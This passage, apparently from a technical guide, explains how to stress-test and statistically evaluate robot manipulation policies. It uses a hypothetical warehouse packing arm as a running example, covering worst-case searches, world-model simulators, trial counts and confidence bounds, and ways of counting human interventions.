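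Retraining in simulation recovered most of the loss. For each bad shape, Goel and colleagues trained a copy of the connector policy on that shape and the ordinary one. The copies succeeded on their own bad shapes in 90% and 82.5% of real attempts. The paper reports no loss on the ordinary connector, but its figures for the first copy are less clear. That copy's success on the ordinary connector fell from 90% to 85% on the real arm, which could be chance, and from 96% to 87.5% in simulation.

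Simulation probably matched reality closely partly because the plastic was rigid, and Goel and colleagues warn against assuming such a match for every task. Pouches bend and their contents move, so the packing team would do better to make misshapen pouches by hand. It could overfill some, empty others by half, fold the corners, and shake the contents to one end.

### RoboART: predicting trouble from edited photographs

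*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method that predicts a robot's success rate under new conditions from photographs alone. These predictions can help a team decide which conditions are worth testing before it sets any of them up.

The first step is to edit photographs from the robot's cameras. An image generator receives an instruction such as "add a person close to the table" and produces four versions. A vision-language model picks the best one, or rejects all four if none shows the change properly. This process produced 100 edited images for each condition.

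The second step is to measure how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. RoboART compares the policy's internal features for the image with those for its most similar ordinary photographs, and averages the differences. An image counts as an anomaly if this average exceeds a threshold, and

predicted success rate = 1 − share of edited images that are anomalies.

The researchers set the threshold from the policy's ordinary success rate. The two policies in the study picked up objects in about 65% of ordinary attempts, so about 35% of ordinary photographs should count as anomalies. If 80 of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 20%.

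To check the predictions, Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 attempts on a real arm under twelve conditions, including coloured light, coloured backgrounds, extra objects and a person nearby. The average gap between predicted and real success rates was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, even though the more than 3,000 demonstrations included objects in many positions. A person standing close to the table made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table height would matter much more.

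Each real success rate comes from only about 20 attempts, so chance could explain gaps of this size. The error of 0.10 may also be partly luck. When the researchers used real photographs of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the error for the same policy was 0.20, although they had only a fifth as many images. RoboART also treats unfamiliarity as a sign of failure, so, like a novelty alarm, it cannot predict the effect of a change that the camera does not show, such as a heavier filling. The edits change the light without changing the shadows, and an added object may look inconsistent across camera views.

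People also have to list the conditions that might cause failures, and RoboART ranks those without searching for others. That may be enough for the packing team's first pass, and the team can avoid editing images by photographing real pouches under real lamps.

### Tests inside learned video simulators

Newer methods let the policy act inside a video world model, a network that generates what the cameras would show if the robot carried out its planned motions. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo video generator to do this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They edited a photograph of the scene, generated matching views for the other cameras, and let the policy respond to the video as the model produced it.

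A comparison with more than 1,600 real attempts by eight versions of a policy showed that the simulator ranked the versions well. For the best version, it also correctly predicted that new objects would lower the success rate more than new backgrounds or clutter would. But the simulator's predicted success rates were too low overall.

Simulation also allowed the team to look for harm without endangering anyone. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot reached for it and touched a person's hand. In another scene, it closed a laptop with scissors on the keyboard. The researchers rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot did the same.

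Each video lasted eight seconds, shorter than the packing arm's ten-second rollout. Small objects and contact remained difficult to simulate, and sometimes an object appeared from nowhere. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a benchmark that tested several such video models, found that when the instruction describes something that could not happen in the scene, apparent success is often hallucinated.

A video model can also miss failures. The same motion may have several outcomes, and a single video shows only one of them. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, steer the video towards a bad outcome described in words, such as "the coffee beans spill". The model builds each video from random noise, so they adjust the noise to increase

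[log p(yes) − log p(no)] + plausibility.

The first part measures how strongly a vision-language model judges that the video shows the described event. The second keeps the noise statistically similar to random noise, because the simulator generates impossible events when the noise strays too far. In tests on recorded manipulation failures, the simulator reproduced 94% of them with steering, up from 54% without it. The steered video showed beans spilling from an open bag but not from a closed one.

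That is a promising result for pouches, but the model can show only the kinds of events it has learned. A driving model not trained on collisions could not generate them, even with steering. Each video also takes several minutes to generate.

*World Models Dream of Success* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) gives a reason to check a world model before trusting it as a simulator. Of 484 motion sequences that had failed when executed in LIBERO, a world model with ordinary further training rated about 80% as likely successes. Training on executed failures lowered this share to between 30% and 43% in four versions of the model. But in the version studied most closely, the share of real successes rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%.

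The Veo simulator's predictions were too pessimistic and this one's were too optimistic, so the packing team could not apply a standard correction. It would have to replay its own recorded successes and failures in the simulator and count how many the simulator reproduces correctly. *Where World Models Break* (2026) goes further and searches for valid starting states and motions that make the simulator itself predict wrongly. Without such checks, a search may find no failures only because the simulator cannot show them.

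### Searching for harm

Eva-VLA, Geometric Red-Teaming and Q-DEG maximise task failure. They therefore score a safe stop the same as a split pouch and do not count harm during successful rollouts. The LIBERO benchmarks have the same two limitations.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, search for hazard positions that lead the robot to cause harm. They add one hazard, such as a knife, to a LIBERO scene and leave the task unchanged. To choose its starting position, they record the gripper's normal path and put the hazard where the gripper travels, closes or shakes. After each attempt, they find the point where the gripper came closest to the hazard, or closed nearest to it, and move the hazard about a centimetre towards that point. If the new position would make objects overlap, they halve the step. The search ends when the robot causes the specified harm, or after ten rounds.

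Across six policies, the robot did the specified harm in 65% to 95.5% of attempts. π0.5 had the highest rate and still completed 62% of its tasks in these scenes. More than half of its attempts must therefore have both completed the task and caused the harm, and a search for task failures would not have counted them. On real arms, π0 and π0.5 grasped a knife lying on the target or knocked over cups in their path in more than 80% of attempts.

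Zhang and colleagues also built a monitor that reads π0's internal features and stops the arm. It reduced the rate of harm from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it was trained on and from 98.3% to 46.7% on other tasks. However, it lowered success in ordinary scenes by 4 and 10 percentage points respectively. A search with the monitor on could then focus on scenes where the monitor fails to prevent harm.

The packing team should search in this way from the start, with the monitor, the stop and the recovery rule all running at their real speeds. A suitable score for one rollout is

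score = r + 10u,

where u is 1 for an unsafe failure and 0 otherwise, and r is how close the arm came to breaking any harm limit, from 0 to 1. If the arm squeezes a pouch with 30 newtons and the limit is 40, r is 0.75. For a minimum distance, r is the limit divided by the measured distance. Once the arm breaks a limit, r stays at 1. This part gives the search something to follow before it has found any unsafe failures, as the change in motions does in Eva-VLA.

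In a hypothetical test with two lamp positions, the policy would fail on 90 of 100 pouches under lamp A, but the monitor would stop 87 of those attempts in time. Under lamp B, the policy would fail on only 30 of 100, but the images would look normal to the monitor, which would stop only 5 of those attempts. If every failure that the monitor misses splits a pouch, lamp A causes 3 unsafe failures and lamp B causes 25. Scoring tests by unsafe failures instead of all task failures would therefore change the search's choice from lamp A to lamp B.

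To include unsafe successes, the team can set u to 1 whenever the arm breaks a harm limit. The score still doesn't count needless stops or silent failures in the "succeed" column of the envelope, so the team needs a separate search for those.

### Does retraining remove a weakness or move it?

Retraining on the conditions a search finds usually improves performance in those conditions. In the Eva-VLA experiments, Liu and colleagues reduced π0.5's worst-case failure rate from 85.8% to 56.8% for rotations and from 12.3% to 6.3% for lighting, while its failure rate in normal conditions rose only from 4% to 5%. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where RoboART predicted the worst performance. Success in those conditions rose two- to sevenfold, and it also rose under other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no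 demonstrations.

Zhao and colleagues ran a harder test by trying each retrained policy on failure scenes that a different search had found and that they had held back from training. The table gives success rates for two of their three policies.

| Policy | Ordinary tasks | Scenes found by CMA-ES | Scenes found by Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, original | 98.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| π0.5, retrained on CMA-ES scenes | 93.6% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
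| π0.5, retrained on Q-DEG scenes | 95.6% | 58.0% | 81.8% |
| π0-FAST, original | 96.8% | 27.9% | 54.8% |
| π0-FAST, retrained on CMA-ES scenes | 82.6% | 24.8% | 36.9% |
| π0-FAST, retrained on Q-DEG scenes | 89.6% | 29.8% | 56.1% |

For π0.5, retraining on either set helped with both. For π0-FAST, retraining on the CMA-ES scenes lowered success in all three columns. Retraining on the more varied Q-DEG scenes barely helped with the searched failures and lowered success on ordinary tasks by 7 points. On a further set of difficult scenes, found by random sampling, π0-FAST's success rose from 29% to 38% after retraining on the CMA-ES scenes and to 49% after retraining on the Q-DEG scenes. Training on varied failures seems to work better than training on many versions of the same one, but the gain on searched failures can be very small.

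Even this table cannot rule out new weaknesses, because the searches that produced its scenes ran against the original policies. Checking for them requires a new search against the retrained policy. The old scenes are still useful starting points, because in RedVLA, scenes refined against one policy also tended to cause more harm with other policies.

### A worst-case test for the packing arm

The team wants to know whether it can let the arm handle glossy, soft pouches in the evening. For the test, the team suspends the rule that sends these pouches to a person, fills them with rice or water, and keeps everyone out of the cell. The numbers below are illustrative.

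The team varies the lamp's angle from overhead (0–50°), its compass direction, the brightness at the conveyor (150–500 lux), the pouch's rotation, and its distance from the middle of the belt. It repeats the test with three sets of pouches that sag by 2, 5 and 8 centimetres. These limits come from the envelope, but the team excludes lamp positions that the building's walls and shelves would block.

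In the first pass, the team keeps the arm still, photographs pouches under 200 lamp settings, and scores how unfamiliar each image is to the policy. It then tests the arm under the 20 settings that gave the most unfamiliar images and under 10 random ones. It includes the random settings because the policy may also fail on images that score as familiar.

The team then searches with CMA-ES, starting from the worst of those settings and running ten rounds, with eight settings per round and three rollouts per setting. That makes 240 rollouts for each set of pouches, or nearly five hours if each rollout takes ten seconds and each reset takes a minute. The score is r + 10u, with the monitor and stop switched on. The team also runs 240 rollouts on random settings within the same limits, to check whether the search does better than chance.

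To confirm the failures, the team repeats the five worst settings with fresh pouches and counts only the new results, because a setting can look bad by chance. If all 80 settings had the same 20% rate of unsafe failure, there would be a 47% chance that at least one failed all three of its trials. The team also moves the lamp by 5 degrees each way to see how large the dangerous area is. Even a small area matters if a fixed lamp shines from there.

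The team can first try to repair a failure by moving or shading a lamp, which takes less work than retraining and leaves the policy unchanged. If that is impossible, the team can tighten the envelope or lower the alarm threshold. Retraining is the last resort because it also requires recalibrating the monitor. After any repair, the team searches for failures again, once from the inputs it found earlier and once from a new random start.

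The team should fix the number of searches in advance, or it may continue until one happens to find nothing. If it allows three, for example, and the third still finds a lamp setting under which the arm splits pouches before the monitor can stop it, the glossy, soft pouches continue to go to a person.

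## How many trials a safety claim needs

A worst-case search can show that the packing arm splits pouches under a certain lamp, but not how often it will split them in a normal week. Estimating that rate takes ordinary trials, usually more than researchers run. According to the survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), papers in its field typically report 10 to 20 real trials per condition, without confidence intervals. For example, Huang, Wei and colleagues ran each of three real tasks ten times at each camera position in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026).

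### What ten trials can support

If the arm packs nine of ten pouches safely, its true success rate could be well below 90%, because a less reliable arm can also get that result by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result, which here is 55.5% to 99.7%. An arm with a true rate of 55.5% would have only a 2.5% chance of nine or more successes, and an arm with a true rate of 99.7% would have only a 2.5% chance of nine or fewer. With 90 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 82% and 95%.

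The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs only a pocket calculator. For an observed success rate p̂ in n trials, and z = 1.96, *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) gives it as

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²).

One robot in that paper assembled a gear in 25 of 30 attempts, so the interval for its success rate runs from 66% to 93%. For nine successes in ten attempts, the formula gives 60% to 98%. The exact method is more conservative, which suits a safety claim.

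The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that even a perfect score of 20 successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate as low as 83.2%. It also warns that a difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be due to chance.

### The rule of three

Unsafe failures should be rare, so a test may contain none. Let p be the true rate of unsafe failure. The chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits a clean test is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

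(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials with no unsafe behaviour, the team can be 95% confident that the rate of unsafe behaviour is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. At ten seconds per rollout and a minute per reset, 300 trials take about six hours and 30,000 take about 24 days of continuous testing.

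This is why the equipment that protects people needs a different kind of evidence. Confirming the Siemens emergency-stop system's rate of 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour by testing one system would take 500 million hours, or about 57,000 years, without a dangerous failure.

A test that allows no unsafe failures is also hard to pass. An arm with a true unsafe failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without one. The team can improve the odds by allowing one or two failures and running more trials.

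| Unsafe failures allowed | Trials for a 1% bound | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 300 trials, sees one failure, and then runs another 175 to qualify under the second row. An arm with a true failure rate of 1% would pass this improvised test about 7.5% of the time, instead of 5%, because it gets two chances.

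### What the trials must share with the work

The bound assumes that trials are independent and drawn at random from the conditions the arm will work in. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, explain that testers break this assumption if they continue until enough results look good or run trials while the light changes at sunset. They advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first trial.

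Repeating trials with the same few objects is a less obvious mistake. For claims about unseen objects, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) uses the number of objects, not rollouts, as the sample size. Suppose the arm splits every pouch of one design in 20 and none of the others. A team that tests ten designs 30 times each has a 60% chance of missing the bad designs and seeing 300 clean trials. Those trials support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for the ten designs, but the bound for designs in general is 26% because only ten were sampled. Cui and colleagues ran 500 simulated attempts per condition in LIBERO-RIG, but they caution that their uncertainty estimates rest on only ten tasks per group.

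The trials must also use the same policy, monitor, alarm threshold and speed limits as the deployed arm. After retraining, the count of trials starts again from zero.

### Retesting what a search has found

Some of the failures at the worst lamp setting the search found may be bad luck, so the team retests that setting with fresh pouches. Selection can also make a robot look better than it is. *SuperSuit* (2026) tested three saved versions of each policy, with 20 real attempts per task, and reported the best. The paper notes that this raises the reported rates and that its confidence intervals do not account for it.

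If 60 fresh trials at the worst lamp setting produce no unsafe failures, the unsafe failure rate there is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. But a team that retests five settings has five chances of being wrong. To be 95% confident in all five bounds together, it can require 99% confidence in each. The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.6, and 60 trials without an unsafe failure at a setting give an upper bound of 7.4% for that setting.

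To get an average rate for the arm's work, the team has to weight each condition by how often it occurs:

overall rate = Σ (share of picks in the condition × unsafe failure rate in the condition).

Suppose the arm fails unsafely on 0.2% of ordinary picks and on 30% of picks under one lamp position, and one pick in 1,000 happens under that position. The overall failure rate is 0.23%, only slightly above the ordinary rate. But if the lamp stays in that position for an evening, the arm will split about 30 of every 100 pouches. A safety report therefore needs both the overall rate and a separate list of known bad conditions, with fresh trial results for each and what the team did about it.

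### Tests that may stop early

Sequential tests let a team check the results after every trial without the bias of the improvised extension above. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents one called STEP, which compares two policies. The user sets a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of a false conclusion, such as 5%. STEP divides that risk among the points where the test could stop, then works out in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each one.

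STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. In one real test, two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 attempts each, and STEP could have identified the better one after 19 to 23 attempts each, depending on the maximum number allowed. Smaller differences take more trials to detect. When a robot put a carrot on a plate in 59% of attempts under one mix of scenes and 68% under another, 100 attempts each were too few to establish a difference. The researchers estimate that if those were the true rates, a reliable answer would require a maximum of about 500 attempts.

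A graded score carries more information than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use such scores in a test called N-SCORE. It keeps a running total of evidence, E, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the total:

E ← E × [1 + ξ(r_new − r_old)].

The scores r run from 0 to 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen using only earlier pairs. If the new policy is no better than the old one, E has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so evaluators stop the test if E reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. If ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.4 higher in every pair, E grows by 20% per pair and passes 20 after 17 pairs. N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than fixed-size tests.

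The packing team could use these tests to check whether a repair helped, with a score based on how close the arm came to a harm limit. But the tests can't reduce the number of trials without an unsafe failure that a 1% bound requires. An arm that fails unsafely in 1% of trials has a 61% chance of completing 50 trials without an unsafe failure, so no analysis can rule out that rate after 50 clean trials. A safety test can stop early only if the arm exceeds the allowed number of failures.

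### Getting more from each real trial

Vincent and colleagues calculate the tightest possible lower bound on a policy's success rate from a small number of rollouts. They tested a robot that pours ice from a red cup in two unfamiliar scenes, one of which contained a second red object. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts without the second red object and in 4 of 50 with it. The true success rates were therefore at least 64.1% and 3.5%, with 95% confidence. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the policy in the scene without the second red object but not in the other. Each bound applies only to the scene where the trials took place.

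They also bound the whole distribution of a continuous measurement, such as peak force. A simpler, slightly looser version allows a margin of √(3/(2n)) at every force level at once. If 5% of 300 rollouts exceed 30 newtons, the true share is below about 12%. This would give the team some evidence about near misses even if no pouch splits.

**Adding simulated trials.** Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe SureSim, which uses a few real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. The team runs n real trials and recreates each one in simulation, then runs N more simulated trials. In its simplest form, the estimate is

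average of (real − simulated) over the n pairs + average of the N simulated scores.

If the simulator predicts 80% success but is 10 points too optimistic on the paired real and simulated trials, the corrected estimate is 70%. In tests with 60 real trials on toy kitchen objects, this correction reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25% when real and simulated scores were moderately to strongly correlated (0.59 and 0.72). It did not reduce the number when the correlation was about zero. Soft pouches are hard to simulate, so the packing team should measure the correlation on a few dozen pairs before investing in a simulator.

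*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) automates robot trials so that they can run around the clock. One trained model detects from an image whether the task succeeded, and a second policy returns the objects to their starting places. The system ran about 850 episodes in 24 hours, during which people intervened three times, and its results closely matched those of human evaluators. At that pace, 30,000 trials would take about five weeks.

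AutoEval's errors matter more for safety claims than for comparing policies. In a check of 50 trials, it wrongly recorded three as successes, and the reset failed in each of those three. If a judge misses a share m of unsafe failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n(1 − m)), so a judge that misses half of them needs 300 apparently clean trials to support even a 2% bound. Scores also drifted after about eight hours because the motors overheated, and the researchers now pause the robot for 20 minutes every six hours. The system cannot vary the lighting or the camera, so it would suit the carton trials better than the lamp tests.

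### Blind, randomised trials

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) is a good example of how to run real trials. The team compared policies in 1,800 real rollouts, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. It grouped the rollouts into bundles in which the policies ran in random order from the same starting scene, and the operator did not know which policy was in control. The operator recreated the scene by moving the objects until the live camera image matched an overlaid reference image.

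Evaluators answered yes-or-no questions about each rollout, such as whether the robot had dropped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 rollouts and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of them. This disagreement rate is low enough for comparing policies, but more than twice the 1% rate the packing team wants to rule out. The packing team should therefore have two people review the video and force log of every rollout.

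The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise because they rely on too few trials. For its own tests under unfamiliar conditions, the team chose changes that were easy to set up and avoided those that would make many attempts fail, so its results do not represent a worst case.

### A test plan for the packing arm

The team finishes its worst-case search and repairs, then freezes the software and writes down the plan below. The shares and limits are illustrative. As in the search, pouches contain rice or water and nobody enters the cell.

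| Condition | Share of current picks | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matte cartons, daytime lamps | 60% | 288 | At most 1 unsafe failure in the first four rows together |
| Matte cartons, evening lamps | 20% | 96 | As above |
| Glossy cartons, daytime lamps | 15% | 72 | As above |
| Soft matte pouches, daytime lamps | 5% | 24 | As above |
| Extra soft matte pouches, daytime lamps | – | 36 | No unsafe failure in all 60 trials with these pouches |
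| Glossy, soft pouches, evening lamps | None (a person packs them) | 480 | At most 1 unsafe failure |
| Each of the five worst lamp settings from the search | – | 60 | No unsafe failure |
| Dummy items from the "always stop" column | None | 60 | No attempt to pack |

The first four rows follow the warehouse's normal mix, so their 480 trials support a 1% bound on the arm's overall rate without further weighting. The team tests extra pouches because 24 clean trials would give a bound of 12% for that condition, while 60 would lower it to 5%. For the glossy pouches, the team uses every design the supplier ships and blocks out daylight so that sunset doesn't change the lighting partway through.

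The plan comes to 1,356 trials, or about 26 hours of robot time. If a lamp setting fails, the team adds it to the list of bad conditions, moves or shades the lamp, and then repeats the trials in every condition that the change affects.

Passing the test would justify letting the arm pack glossy pouches of rice, but not of cooking oil. At a 1% failure rate and $100 per split, damage from oil would average $1 per pick, as much as paying a worker to handle each pouch. Lowering the bound on the failure rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean trials with liquid-filled pouches, or 58 hours of robot time.

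## Counting human help in measured performance

During the trials above, nobody helps the packing arm finish a pick. Once it works in the warehouse, staff will free snagged pouches, correct its grip from a screen and restart it after stops, so its results will partly depend on their work. A 96% success rate could come from an arm that works alone or from one with a worker beside it all day, and a buyer can't tell which unless the team has counted the help.

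An intervention is any human action during operation that changes what the robot does or restores its working state. The unaided success rate is the share of attempts the robot would complete without intervention.

### How help enters a result

| Form of help | Example with the packing arm | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Full remote control | A person steers the arm through a whole pick | The pick counts as a success, although the policy did none of it |
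| Brief remote correction | A person nudges the gripper a centimetre to the left | A probable failure becomes a success |
| Remote choice | A person marks a grasp point on the camera image | The arm moves by itself, so the pick may pass as unaided |
| On-site rescue | A worker frees a snagged pouch | The pick may succeed, and the next one starts from a clear scene |
| Reset between trials | A worker puts a dropped pouch back on the belt | One failure cannot cause the next |
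| Tidy starting scene | A worker spaces the pouches out and lays them flat | Every pick is easier |
| Removed attempts | The team deletes a failure as "operator error" | The success rate rises |

Most intervention counts leave out resets, tidied scenes and discarded attempts, although these can change a result as much as remote control can. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a real-robot benchmark with 50 attempts at each of ten tabletop tasks, standardises how operators reset the scene but still lists variation in their resets among the factors that can affect its results.

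Removing failed attempts has a large effect when failures are rare. If 40 of 1,000 picks fail and the team deletes 20 of those failures, the success rate rises from 96% to about 98%, and the robot seems to fail half as often. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a benchmark with a stricter rule. A real arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and a run in which it moves nothing stays in the data, recorded as an operation unfinished at the time limit. If an item ends up outside the workspace, it counts as an operation the robot will never complete.

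### One log, six measures

Suppose the packing arm attempts 1,000 picks in ten hours. It completes 910 of them without help. Staff intervene once in each of another 60, and 50 of those end with the item in its box. The remaining 30 picks fail without any intervention, and the conveyor carries the items to a table where staff pack them by hand. These numbers, like the others for the packing arm, are illustrative.

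Let N be the number of attempts, S the number completed, H the number with help, S_H the number completed with help, K the number of interventions, T the operating time and T_h the time under human control. Assume each intervention lasts 30 seconds.

| Measure | Formula | Packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Success with help | S / N | 96% |
| Unaided success | Between (S − S_H) / N and (S − S_H + H) / N | 91% to 97% |
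| Interventions per attempt | K / N | 0.06 |
| Share of time under human control | T_h / T | 5% |
| Mean time between interventions (MTBI) | T / K | 10 minutes |
| Tasks per hour | S / T | 96 |

Unaided success can only be given as a range, because the log does not record what would have happened without help. The arm would have completed 910 picks by itself if all 60 helped picks had failed without help, and 970 if all 60 had succeeded, including the ten that failed after somebody stepped in. The range also assumes that the outcome of one pick does not affect later picks. If a snagged pouch would have blocked the arm for the next ten picks, the unaided rate could be below 91%.

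Leaving out the helped picks still overstates the robot's performance, because staff mostly step in when a pick looks difficult. It gives 910 successes in 940 picks, or 96.8%, which is close to the top of the range.

A worker would have to intervene 48 times in an eight-hour shift to keep this arm running, yet a sales brochure could truthfully say that it succeeds 96% of the time and works by itself for 95% of the day. If each intervention took three minutes instead of 30 seconds, the share of time under human control would rise from 5% to 30%, but the mean time between interventions (MTBI) would still be ten minutes.

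None of the six measures includes items that the arm never attempts. Suppose 100 glossy pouches went straight to a person that day, as the operating envelope requires. They are not failures, but the arm attempted only 1,000 of the day's 1,100 items and packed 910 without help, which is 83% of the total. A warehouse manager needs that figure to plan how many staff to hire.

### Tasks per hour and time between interventions

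Researchers usually test a policy on separate attempts, each starting with a fresh scene. In continuous work, small errors can build up from one attempt to the next until somebody has to step in. Tommoro Robotics, a robot developer, therefore argues in *Habilis-β* (2026) for having the robot repeat a task for an hour and reporting both tasks per hour and mean time between interventions (MTBI). The company records an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or, on a real robot, the operator has to end the attempt.

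In the real-world test, a humanoid robot took one item from each of two bins and dropped both into a box moving on a conveyor. The table compares Tommoro's policy, Habilis-β, with two versions of π0.5.

| Policy | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, ordinary training data | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5, Tommoro's training data | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
| Habilis-β | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

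Tommoro's training data include recordings of people repeating the task without a break, which show how the scene changes between cycles. These data account for much of the improvement, since they also raised π0.5's results. Even so, Habilis-β needed about 26 interventions in an hour. Staff also shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row, and refilled them if they were nearly empty and the robot had failed three times in a row. Neither action counts as an intervention under Tommoro's definition.

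The simulated results show why one of these measures alone is not enough. Tommoro shortened the parts of the demonstrations in which the arm moves through free space, which made the trained policy faster. Tasks per hour rose from 250.5 to 572.6, while MTBI fell from 72.4 to 39.2 seconds. The success rate per attempt rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, but the robot made more attempts per hour and so failed more often per hour.

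If the packing arm ran at half speed and still needed help with 6% of picks, its mean time between interventions (MTBI) would double to 20 minutes, even though it would need just as much help per item.

MTBI also depends on how long the testers wait. In Tommoro's simulations, the time limit was 15 seconds for two tasks and 30 seconds for the third, an average of 20. The GR00T N1.5 policy succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts and still had an MTBI of 20.4 seconds. With a limit of ten minutes, a robot that never moved would have an MTBI of ten minutes.

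Arkhangelskiy expresses the effect of the time limit in two formulas. For a limit of τ seconds,

units per hour = 3600 / (average time of the operations completed within τ)

mean time between failures or assists = (average time per operation, counting at most τ) / (share of operations not completed within τ).

Raising the time limit τ brings slow successes into the average time, which lowers the units per hour. Fewer operations time out, and those that do take longer, which raises the time between failures. The same robot can therefore look more productive or more reliable depending on the limit, so a report should state it. In the same benchmark, the ACT policy ranked third of four by average time relative to a person, but first by how often it would beat a person's time. The benchmark's main score excludes time for resets, recovery and interventions, and Arkhangelskiy warns that it does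 not translate directly into production output.

More seriously, MTBI can reward the wrong behaviour. When the packing arm stops safely and calls a worker, the call counts as an intervention, but a silent failure does not, because nobody comes. The 30 unaided failures in the log therefore have no effect on the arm's ten-minute MTBI. A more cautious alarm would turn some of them into calls for help and so worsen the arm's MTBI. Tommoro's protocol avoids this because it counts every attempt that runs out of time as an intervention, but a warehouse log may not.

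### Time under human control

A person can contribute a lot to a result while controlling the robot for less than half the time. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people could correct the π0.5 policy with a gamepad while it worked. The policy had full control unless the person moved the joystick, in which case the system either gave the person full control or blended their motions with the policy's.

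Thirteen people used the system with a real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup, watching through a webcam.

| Who controlled the arm | Success rate | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 0% |
| Person throughout | 34.5% | 100% |
| Shared, equal blend | 64.3% | 45.4% |
| Shared, blend that depends on agreement | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Shared, person takes over completely | 77.4% | 44.3% |

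The person and the policy did better together than either did alone, so crediting the extra successes entirely to the person would be wrong. Reporting the combined success rate of 77.4% as the policy's own would be much more misleading, because it is more than nine times what the policy achieved by itself. People probably did so poorly when they steered throughout because they had only 50 seconds per attempt and a single camera view.

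Experience seems to reduce the help needed. On ten simulated tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 15.0% of attempts. With an expert user, it succeeded in 92.6% to 97.4%, with human input during 10.8% to 30.0% of steps. A supplier's engineers are likely to be experts too, so a warehouse should measure how much time its own staff need.

The share of time under human control also leaves out the time people spend watching. Each participant had to follow the whole attempt to know when to step in, so the robot took up all of that person's attention. The packing arm's 5% could be the same whether a worker watches it for all ten hours or looks after ten arms and comes when called.

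Some published intervention rates describe training and have nothing to do with the trials behind the success rate. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a real arm on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel. The arm learned by trial and error while a person corrected it. They defined the intervention rate as

intervention steps / all robot steps during training.

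Adding a learned module that detects when the robot has stopped making progress and automatically steers it back cut the human intervention rate during training from 34.3% to 14.6%. The success rate, measured after training over 20 attempts per task, rose from 81% to 88%. The 14.6% therefore measures how much work it took to teach the robot, though readers could easily mistake it for the share of post-training attempts in which people helped.

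### Why help distorts safety figures more

Suppose one of the packing arm's 1,000 picks ended in an unsafe failure in which nobody intervened, an observed rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that in eight of the 60 interventions, a worker stopped the arm just before it would probably have hit a shelf or the side of the conveyor. If all eight would have been unsafe failures, the arm alone would have had nine, a rate of 0.9%.

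Human help affects the success figures much less than the figures for unsafe failures. Even if every pick that received help would have failed without it, failures would rise only from 40 to 90. Unsafe failures are so rare that preventing a few can remove most of them from the record, and a good helper will try hardest to prevent them.

If q_i is the chance that intervention i prevented an unsafe failure, and U is the number that happened anyway, the estimate for the arm alone is

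unaided unsafe rate = (U + Σ q_i) / N.

If each of the eight interventions had a 50% chance of having prevented harm, the rate would be 0.5%. Without judgements about individual interventions, anywhere from none to all of the 60 might have prevented harm, so the log alone is compatible with any rate from 0.1% to 6.1%.

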